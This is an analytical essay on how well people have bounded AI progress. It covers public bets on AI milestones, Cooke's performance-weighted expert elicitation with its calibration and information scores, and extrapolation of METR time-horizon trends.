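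| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible with automatic checking of citations. Reliability is in dispute |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | AI can write programs this long. "Bug-free" is the obstacle |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
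| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | In dispute. The best candidates are in mathematics |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible. Metaculus forecasters gave a similar task 90% |

Even on the last task, a capable AI could fail by being unreliable. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the AI must convert all 20 papers. The Lean code released with OpenAI's October theorems missed the main result about 13% of the time. An AI with that failure rate would have only about a 6% chance of converting all 20. Converting someone else's proof is different from formalising a new one, and a serious attempt would include more checking, but a very capable system could still fail.

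AI can fail two of the ten tasks and still win, so Marcus wins if it fails the book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery. A reader of the bet complained that these three verge on superhuman ability. Suppose AI were certain to do the other seven, and its chances on these three were equal and independent. Each chance would have to exceed 55% for Brundage to have the 91% chance of winning that he needs. Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025. He may well win, but he could do so even if AI had done seven of the ten things he listed.

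On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". He did not grade them one by one, and the figure seems too low unless every mention of reliability means near-perfection. In July, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a counterexample to a conjecture dating from 1939, and Marcus would have to explain why such results do not qualify for the discovery task. He could reasonably answer that a Nobel-calibre discovery has to change a field, or that people did too much of the work.

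Marcus has done well in disputing Elon Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus rejected the forecast in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the proposed bet to $10 million. Musk did not reply, and the date passed without such an AI. In August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which Marcus also doubts. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had earlier challenged Musk to bet on his expectation of AGI by 2029 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, and that offer is still unresolved.

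But "AI will not surpass every human within 20 months" is a very loose bound, and Marcus did worse when he was more specific. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy", and that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A dismissal is not a complete claim, but if Marcus meant that Schmidt's forecast had a 2% chance of coming true, his Brier score is 0.96.

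Scoring Marcus fairly would require grading all his forecasts, including the forgotten ones. The programmer Dan Luu has graded Ed Zitron's forecasts, but Zitron is a commentator on the AI business, not a researcher, so those grades are little evidence of how well experts forecast.

### Bets that sceptics lost

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, thought that fears of imminent AGI were overblown. They wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within about three to seven years. They offered a bet on a list of milestones, and two people took it.

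Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market page, reproduces much of the list. AI had to score more than 90% on MATH (a set of competition-style problems), score more than 80% on a set of hard programming problems, and win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A robot had to wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, and Tesla's self-driving system had to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Barnett and Besiroglu would win if AI met no more than one milestone on the list by the end of 2025.

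Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both had more than two years left on the bet. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. He read the problems only after an AI had done unexpectedly well on them, decided they were relatively easy, and cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50%. Anyone who plans to claim that AI will fail a test could avoid this mistake by looking at the test first.

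By then Barnett had taken the other side of a different bet, with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan had given ChatGPT his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He and Barnett each staked $500 on whether an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029.

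Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam were a coin toss between an A and a B, an AI would get at least five As out of six only 11% of the time. His earlier expectations therefore amounted to an impossibility claim held with about 89% confidence. After GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning the bet at 10–15%.

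Caplan did not concede, but he wrote that "Base rates have clearly failed me." In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett independently gave GPT-4 the same grade, though he was not yet sure that it could win the bet. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 74 out of 90 on a different midterm, which was also an A.

Caplan's base rate may be correct, but a reader pointed out that someone who always predicts "no" will be right more than 95% of the time and still miss every technology that matters. Planners want bounds mainly for those exceptions.

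The blogger Scott Alexander's bet shows how much can depend on the judge. In June 2022, image generators could not reliably draw a scene with several objects in the right places, an ability called compositionality. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) recalls betting $100 that AI would master it by June 2025. According to Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, a model had to get three of five prompts right, with ten tries at each. One prompt described a stained-glass scene in a library, where a raven holding a key is perched on a woman's shoulder.

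After only three months, Alexander announced that he had won the bet, citing images from Google's Imagen. An independent evaluation found that he had not. Two newer systems failed in January 2024, and ChatGPT 4o passed in 2025. Marcus then accepted in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had strong grounds to say he had won the specifics of the bet, but denied that AI had solved compositionality.

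Both of them can be right. Five prompts with ten tries each are weak evidence of a general ability, and an AI can pass by luck. But the sceptic had agreed to the prompts, and a sceptic who thinks prompts are too easy should object before the result comes in.

### Are robots and products really safer ground?

Sceptics can fairly reply that optimists' forecasts fail too. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of the dates have passed, and by his count none of the forecasts has come true, on time or late. That is a terrible record, even allowing for his choice of forecasts and his strict definition of "driverless". Forecasters in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance of success, but no model succeeded that year, for a Brier score of 0.81. Alexander himself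 had expected such problems to go away with a few months of research.

The sceptics' better argument is that some kinds of negative claim have lasted much longer than others. The milestones in the Barnett–Besiroglu bet are useful evidence because the same two people chose them at the same time, with the same deadline. By late 2025 the test and mathematics milestones had been met, but the dishwashing robot and Tesla milestones had not. Brooks's record and Todd's forecasts fit this pattern. Todd far underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, but he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by 2026.

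Some of this comes from the wording. Barnett and Besiroglu required near-perfect performance in dishwashing and driving but allowed more mistakes on the tests. A score of 90% on MATH allows one wrong answer in ten, while one major mistake per 100,000 miles allows one bad ten-mile trip in 10,000. A robot that handled each dish safely 99% of the time would still break something in a third of 40-dish loads.

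To separate the two explanations, one has to compare physical and digital tasks at similar levels of strictness:

| | One success is enough | The system must be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Three of five image prompts, ten tries each: done in 2025 | 10,000 lines of bug-free code: in dispute |
| Physical | Unloading a dishwasher on film: done in January 2026 | Washing and storing dishes with no breakages at near-human speed: not done by late 2025 |

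Four examples are too few to settle the matter, but how strictly a claim is worded seems to explain much of whether it holds up. The loosely worded claims failed in both rows, even the one about a robot. If the judges apply "bug-free" literally, a claim about software alone may last as long as one about washing up. Marcus's complaint that machines still make things up is also a strict claim about software.

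Physical work probably adds some delay of its own. Brooks argues that ideas, hype, large deployments and changes in the world economy move at different speeds, and that people confuse them. A new model can reach millions of users in a day, while a taxi company has to build cars, map streets and get permits. These steps are slow and mostly visible, so an outsider can count them and work out what cannot happen by next year, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could have counted the steps to the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026.

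But deployment can also surprise people. Brooks did not foresee that SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches by 38% a year for eight years. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a wager on a collapse by the end of 2026, and a reader explains in a comment that the conditions have become impossible to meet because OpenAI and Anthropic have already earned too much. The prediction that AI companies would not find enough paying customers was about deployment, and it did badly.

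A sceptic can also lose every bet about tests without changing their mind about the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people may expect AGI to take decades because they doubt that test scores mean much, rather than because they expect the scores to rise slowly. Caplan has since made a bet that doesn't involve tests, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. He wins $1,000 unless world output reaches at least four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it or less, in some year up to 2044. If either happens, he owes $5,000, so the bet favours him only if he is more than 83% confident that neither will. World output matters far more than a midterm, but a planner who wants to know about next year's AI would have to wait 18 years for the result.

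## The case for structured elicitation and calibration weighting

Roger Cooke, a retired mathematician from Delft University of Technology, thinks a test can show planners in advance which experts to trust. Each expert responds to questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will, and the experts who do best get the most weight in the combined forecast. Reputation does not affect the weights, and Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

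Risk analysts use this method when somebody has to decide before the data exist. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, mention its use on nuclear safety, ice sheets, food-borne disease, and the volcano on Montserrat, where it supported decisions during an eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018. Supporters of the method would agree with Yudkowsky that experts are often bad at judging their own uncertainty. But they think a panel can still be useful, because a few good experts may be enough if the organisers can identify them.

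### Delphi and IDEA

Yudkowsky's panellists had to answer at once and in public. The Delphi method removes both pressures. Experts answer a survey separately and anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers, and they then revise their own. The survey runs for at least two rounds. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who compared such methods for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explain that anonymity should stop dominant people from imposing their opinions, while the feedback lets experts learn from one another.

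Delphi rounds are supposed to bring experts' answers closer together, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because experts who share a mistaken idea will also agree.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts less emphasis on agreement. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss why their answers differ. They then make a second private estimate, which need not differ from the first, and the organisers combine these second estimates. The discussion is mainly meant to reveal where experts have understood the question differently, which would help with words like "driverless" and "prove".

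For each quantity, the organisers ask four things. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put them in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to set their range by adding a little on either side. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how each could come about.

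Suppose the question is how long a job, in hours of skilled human work, AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. An expert gives a low estimate of 50 hours, a high estimate of 600, a best guess of 250, and 80% confidence that the answer lies between the low and high estimates. If she splits the remaining 20% evenly between the two ends, she gives AI a 10% chance of exceeding 600 hours. She has therefore made an impossibility claim at 90% confidence, probably with less discomfort than she would have felt naming something AI won't be able to do.

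Another expert might give the same range a 60% probability, so the organisers have to make the answers comparable before combining them. Murray and colleagues do this by fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers.

None of this shows whether the expert's 80% is credible. Some versions of IDEA include a test for that, taken from Cooke.

### How Cooke's classical model works

Cooke calls his method the classical model because of its links with classical statistics. It begins with seed questions, which are used to test the experts and set each one's weight. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend seed questions in the same field and format as the real ones, since skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another.

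The best seeds are predictions that resolve soon. If the real question concerns the share of European children without vaccinations in 2030, the organisers might hold the session in November and take the seeds from a World Health Organization report due in December. The next best are questions about the past whose answers the experts haven't seen. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seeds for forecasts of prices after Brexit. Experts should have to reason their way to a range for each seed, because remembering an answer is a different skill from forecasting.

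For each seed, an expert gives three numbers: the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) over the long run. After *N* seeds, the organisers work out the observed proportions *s* and measure how far they are from *p*:

*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

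An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. *I* is zero when the two sets of proportions match, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is then

*C* = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*)

With many seeds and a perfectly calibrated expert, 2*N* × *I* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. So *C* is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Analysts often treat a *C* below 0.05 as a fail.

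An expert could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take a background range that extends somewhat beyond all the experts' answers, and calculate the share *r* of it in each of the expert's four bins. The information score is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, averaged over the questions. Hanea and Nane give an example using percentages, with a background range of 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, so halving the width here roughly doubles the score.

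If an expert's calibration score reaches a cut-off, their weight is proportional to that score times their information score. Otherwise, their weight is zero. Organisers can fix the cut-off in advance, but they usually try each possible value and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

The calibration score can vary by a factor of thousands between experts, while the information score usually varies by much less. A badly calibrated expert therefore can't gain much weight by giving precise estimates.

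Cooke's standard model is designed for quantities. He also proposed a version for yes-or-no questions, but Hanea and Nane report that people have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions. To apply the standard model to impossibility claims, researchers would have to recast the claims as numbers, such as the length of the longest job AI can do.

### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose the organisers have the unpublished results of ten new AI tests, each marked out of 100. They ask two experts, A and B, to estimate the best score any system achieved on each test.

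| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | *I* | 2*N* × *I* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.075 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.867 | 17.35 | 0.0006 |

A's observed proportions are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.053 − 0.047 + 0.069 = 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.50, and a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds that value 68% of the time. A's results are about as good as anyone could expect from ten questions.

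B's ranges are too low. Half of the scores were higher than the values B was 95% sure they would not exceed, and this top bin alone adds 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or 1.15, to the sum. A perfectly calibrated expert would perform this badly about six times in 10,000.

Suppose B's ranges were also half as wide as A's, with information scores of 1.14 for B and 0.55 for A. The products are 0.0007 for B and 0.38 for A, so B gets about 0.2% of the weight, or none with a cut-off of 0.05.

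The organisers then average the experts' whole probability distributions, using these weights. This step matters a great deal for upper bounds. Imagine a panel with one expert like A and nine like B, and a real question about the best score on another test next year. A's quantiles are 30, 50 and 70, and each of the others says 20, 30 and 40. The panel's 95% upper bound depends on how the organisers combine the answers:

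| Method | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average the ten 95% quantiles | 43 |
| Average the ten distributions with equal weights | 62.5 |
| Average the distributions with Cooke's weights | 70 |

The first method is the most natural but also the worst, because nine overconfident experts pull the bound down almost to their own figure. When the organisers average distributions instead, A's belief that the score could reach 60 or more stays in the mixture, and even a tenth of the weight is enough to raise the bound substantially.

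Cooke and colleagues regard averaging quantiles as a common and rather severe mistake. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes.

In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' median estimates averaged 533, but combining their probability distributions gave medians close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

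### The record in other fields

Most experts fail the calibration test. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies carried out before 2006 scored below 0.05. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. By 2020, the studies since 2006 covered 530 experts, and about three quarters of them failed.

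These specialists were answering questions about their own fields, so the results support Yudkowsky's doubts about experts far better than one panel's silence does. The results also show that the problem extends well beyond AI.

Combined forecasts did much better. Across 74 studies, Hanea and Nane found that only 6.7% of the combinations, including those that gave every expert equal weight, scored below 0.05. This may be because, as in the panel of ten above, overconfident experts who disagree with one another produce a wide mixture that covers more of the true answers.

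Equal weighting already repairs much of the damage, so the test should be judged by what it adds. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Colson and Cooke multiplied the calibration and information scores of each combined forecast, as the model does for a single expert. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies when the same seeds were used to set the weights and score the forecasts.

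That comparison is too easy, because the organisers had chosen the weights to do well on those same seeds. A fairer test sets the weights on some seeds and judges them on the rest. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seeds, repeated this for every possible choice of that 80%, and averaged the results. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. Unless some of the earlier results changed, they did better in all 16 added studies.

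Performance weights improve on equal weights by giving narrower ranges. On seed questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights roughly doubled the information score, so the product of the two scores was higher despite the lower calibration. But a planner who mainly needs the upper bound to hold might reasonably prefer equal weights and accept a looser bound.

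Performance weights also improved single best guesses, although the model isn't designed to do this. Cooke and colleagues found that the usual method, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 65% larger than those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 46% larger than those from the median of the equally weighted distribution. Equal weighting therefore closed most of the gap. An organiser who has no time to write seed questions can still do much better by asking for ranges, combining them into one equally weighted distribution and taking its median.

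Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, gives another reason to distrust simple averages. Errors in experts' best guesses appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. He uses simulated data to show that the average of such numbers may never stabilize, however large the sample.

### Overfitting and small gains

Critics have two main complaints: the early tests favoured the method, and ten or so seeds are too few to tell experts apart.

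*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the first complaint about a comparison of 45 older studies. Cooke and his co-author Louis Goossens had judged the combinations by the product of calibration and information, which also set the weights, and had used the same seeds for both. Later work has dealt with the reuse of seeds by holding some back, but the 26 wins out of 33 and the 42 out of 49 still rely on the same measure that set the weights. The results for best guesses and an earlier analysis that Colson and Cooke cite partly answer this objection, because they use a different measure. In the earlier analysis, the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back seeds. However, these predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so the evidence is weaker than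 the 75 million suggests.

Other researchers held back one seed question at a time and got weaker results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40.

Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against his method. In his example, two experts forecast a coin that lands heads half the time, and one puts the chance of heads at 80% while the other puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%, which is correct. Now hold back one toss that came up tails. On the remaining tosses the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. The researcher then tests this forecast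 on the missing toss, having given tails only a 32% chance. Holding back a toss that came up heads causes the same error in reverse.

Holding back 20% of the seeds should reduce the bias, but with ten seeds, that leaves only two for the test. If the answer to one of them fell above the combined forecast's 95% quantile, the forecast would still have a calibration score of about 0.19. An average score of 0.43 on tests this small is therefore weak evidence that the ranges contain the answer as often as they should.

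The complaint about the number of seeds comes from the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who published *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* in 2015. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they argued that ten seeds cannot show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than any expert will make.

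A small calculation supports them. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the true answers fall above the expert's 95% quantile three times, in the bin just below the median three times, and in the bin just above it four times. The true answers exceeded the expert's upper bounds six times as often as they should have, yet the expert still passes with a calibration score of 0.06.

Hanea and Nane, who favour the method, describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges for ten seed questions. Their medians differed on only four, where the first expert's were exactly right. The second expert got a calibration score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds. The first got 0.39, because an answer equal to the median counts towards the lower bin, which left the two middle bins uneven. Hanea and Nane conclude that such a gap means little, and warn that the chi-squared distribution fits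 poorly with only ten seeds. But the weights depend on these exact scores, so the expert with the better medians would get about half as much influence as the other.

Cooke's best reply is that real experts often differ enormously. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten seeds are enough to separate A from B in the example above. They are far too few to rank two competent experts, but a planner probably loses little by treating those two as equals. The test is therefore more convincing as a way to remove the worst experts than to set precise weights for the others. Hanea and Nane now suggest at least 15 seeds, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally recommended.

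Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. For each of the 49 panels, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the experts and repeated this 1,000 times. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded those of 95% of its shuffled versions in about two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. Luck might explain the differences in perhaps a fifth of the panels.

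This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging uncertainty. But even if experts differ in skill, a short test may pick out the wrong ones, and the resulting noisy weights can perform worse than equal weights. The evidence therefore doesn't refute the assumption that equal weights are at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does.

Cooke and colleagues' own data show how noisy the weights can be. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, there were 560 ways to choose 13 seeds for setting the weights. Only eight experts got any weight under any of these choices, and seven of the eight ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on which seeds the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that this kind of evidence supports the method in general but not the weights in any one study. In a study labelled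 "San Diego", performance weights did worse than equal weights on held-back seeds, however many seeds the researchers used to set the performance weights.

The calibration formula also assumes the seeds are independent. Ten questions about AI systems that all improved for the same reason contain less information than ten unrelated ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

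Baret and colleagues raise the more practical objection that performance weights may alienate experts, and a distinguished researcher might well resent a weight of zero. Hanea and Nane answer that experts with zero weight still contribute, because everyone's answers help set the background range for each question. In one ice-sheet study, removing an expert with zero weight lowered the combined calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, which also suggests that these scores are fragile.

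Structured elicitation also takes a lot of work. Cooke and colleagues prefer supervised sessions, often one-to-one, and advise against sending a questionnaire to many experts. Someone has to know the field well enough to write good seed questions. Cooke and colleagues consider it even harder to find analysts who understand the statistics and can explain them to the people who will use the forecast.

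### Elicitations about AI

The OECD has used expert panels to judge which human tests AI can pass. In a 2016 pilot, it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills at the time, and whether it would be able to in five years. Every "no" in the five-year forecast was a kind of impossibility claim. The experts spent two days together discussing the 113 questions.

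Later rounds mostly used a modified Delphi method. Experts completed a survey, met online for three hours to discuss the results, and could then change their ratings. In the first of these rounds, the organisers invited the experts to retake the survey, but nobody did. Several had explained in the meeting how they would now answer, so the organisers had to combine the survey ratings with what people had said. The method relies on second estimates, so it does not work well if busy experts make only one.

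None of these rounds used seed questions. The experts gave their views in group discussions, modified Delphi rounds or a single online survey, and nobody's past accuracy affected their influence. This is less surprising given that Bolger and Rowe, the critics of performance weights, helped to choose the method and wrote the OECD's account of it with two others. The OECD also had a reason to seek consensus that doesn't apply to forecasting, which is that AI's current capabilities are in principle knowable.

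Murray and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, use IDEA to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They break an attack into steps and choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI that can do it reliably but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with that AI would succeed in developing a certain kind of malware. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

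Murray and colleagues prepare their experts with simple calibration exercises and bring in superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to question the experts' reasoning. But the exercises don't affect how the team combines the answers. Every expert has an equal chance of supplying each simulated set of estimates, which amounts to equal weighting.

The team also tried an unusual check on a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing its baseline estimates. It replaced three of 12 probabilities with false ones and rewrote the reasons to match. For example, it cut the chance that a ransomware gang would manage to collect a victim's confidential files from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three, though only mildly to the one raised from 70% to 90%, which he thought was "a little high". He knew that some of the numbers might be false. Nobody knows the true probabilities,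 so the check could show only that he and the team held similar views, whereas a seed question has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues have also had a language model play five different cybersecurity specialists. Its instructions include the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident," which is an easy substitute for measuring whether the model is overconfident.

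*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) treats several language models as a panel, tests them on seed questions and weights their answers by Cooke's method. Simple averages did well when all the models were good. Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models, and they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they weren't best on every measure. Among human experts, too, the test is most useful for finding the bad ones. But the questions covered various subjects, and the results don't show how well anyone can forecast AI.

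The AI elicitations by the OECD and SaferAI borrowed discussion and careful questions from risk analysis but left out the weighting that Cooke considers essential. One obstacle to weighting is the lack of resolved forecasts, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's weaknesses. Instead of waiting for forecasts to resolve, organisers could write seed questions about recent results that the experts haven't seen, much as the Brexit researchers did with old food prices.

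## The case for trend lines and fast-progress forecasts instead

Seed questions can pick out experts who judge their own uncertainty well, but those experts still have to rely on their sense of what is hard for a machine. A planner can avoid relying on that sense by measuring how fast AI has been improving, extending the trend to the deadline, and treating whatever lies beyond it as out of reach. The planner can also take the fastest forecast that serious people have published and assume that progress won't be faster.

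Someone who shares Yudkowsky's doubts about experts can still use trend lines or fast-progress forecasts. He thought the 2017 panel lacked even a bad model of progress. A straight line on a graph is a model, even if a bad one, and it gives a number for any date.

### From a time horizon to a bound

The best-known trend line comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is critical of it but quotes a group of forecasters who called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The line is based on a measure called the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half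 the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can work unattended.

The calculation has two steps. For each model, METR fits a curve:

*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long.

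METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR reported an R² of 0.98, so the line accounted for nearly all of the variation.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 56 or 60 minutes for the model that held the record, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on the set of tasks. With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon *m* months later is 2 to the power *m*/*d*, in hours. For November 2026, 20 months on, the possible bounds are:

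| Doubling time | Basis | Bound for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 | 7 hours |
| 5.3 months | Fast end of METR's range for that trend | 14 hours |
| 4 months | Roughly the faster trend since 2024 | 32 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. The seven-month doubling line was too low by a factor of almost four, and the fast end of METR's range was too low by half. Only the four-month line held as an upper bound.

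In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often put his forecasts halfway between the two lines, which proved too slow. For the time horizon, a doubling time of five and a half months would have given 12 hours. A halfway forecast was reasonable for someone who wanted the most likely figure, but someone who wanted an upper bound should have used the faster line.

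Even that line was not always a safe upper bound. In February 2026, when it stood at about 7 hours, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a bound taken from the line for that month probably failed. Some models will be above a line fitted through the middle of the data, so a planner who wants 95% confidence needs to add a margin.

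### Different tasks at the start and finish

METR measured the one-hour starting point on its old tasks and the 27-hour endpoint on a newer, harder set. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have managed less than about 51 minutes on the newer tasks, the four-month line would have ended below 27 hours and failed.

A shift of that size is possible. METR's January 2026 task revision cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks were probably of slightly different difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Working backwards from 27 hours at that rate gives a horizon of 34 minutes in March 2025, and doubling every four months from there gives 18 hours. This check is rough because the best model may be well above the trend, but there is little reason to count the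 32-hour bound as a success.

Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar problem with her forecast. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she extended the trend to a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. She dropped this forecast within two months, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. Compared with the 27 hours, her January forecast looks close and her March forecast looks far too high, though the March forecast might still be right for the old kind of task.

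*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error scaled every horizon equally, it would not change the growth rate, but it would matter to anyone applying the bound to real jobs, because "32 hours" might then mean anything from 14 to 74.

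### AI 2027 as a speed limit

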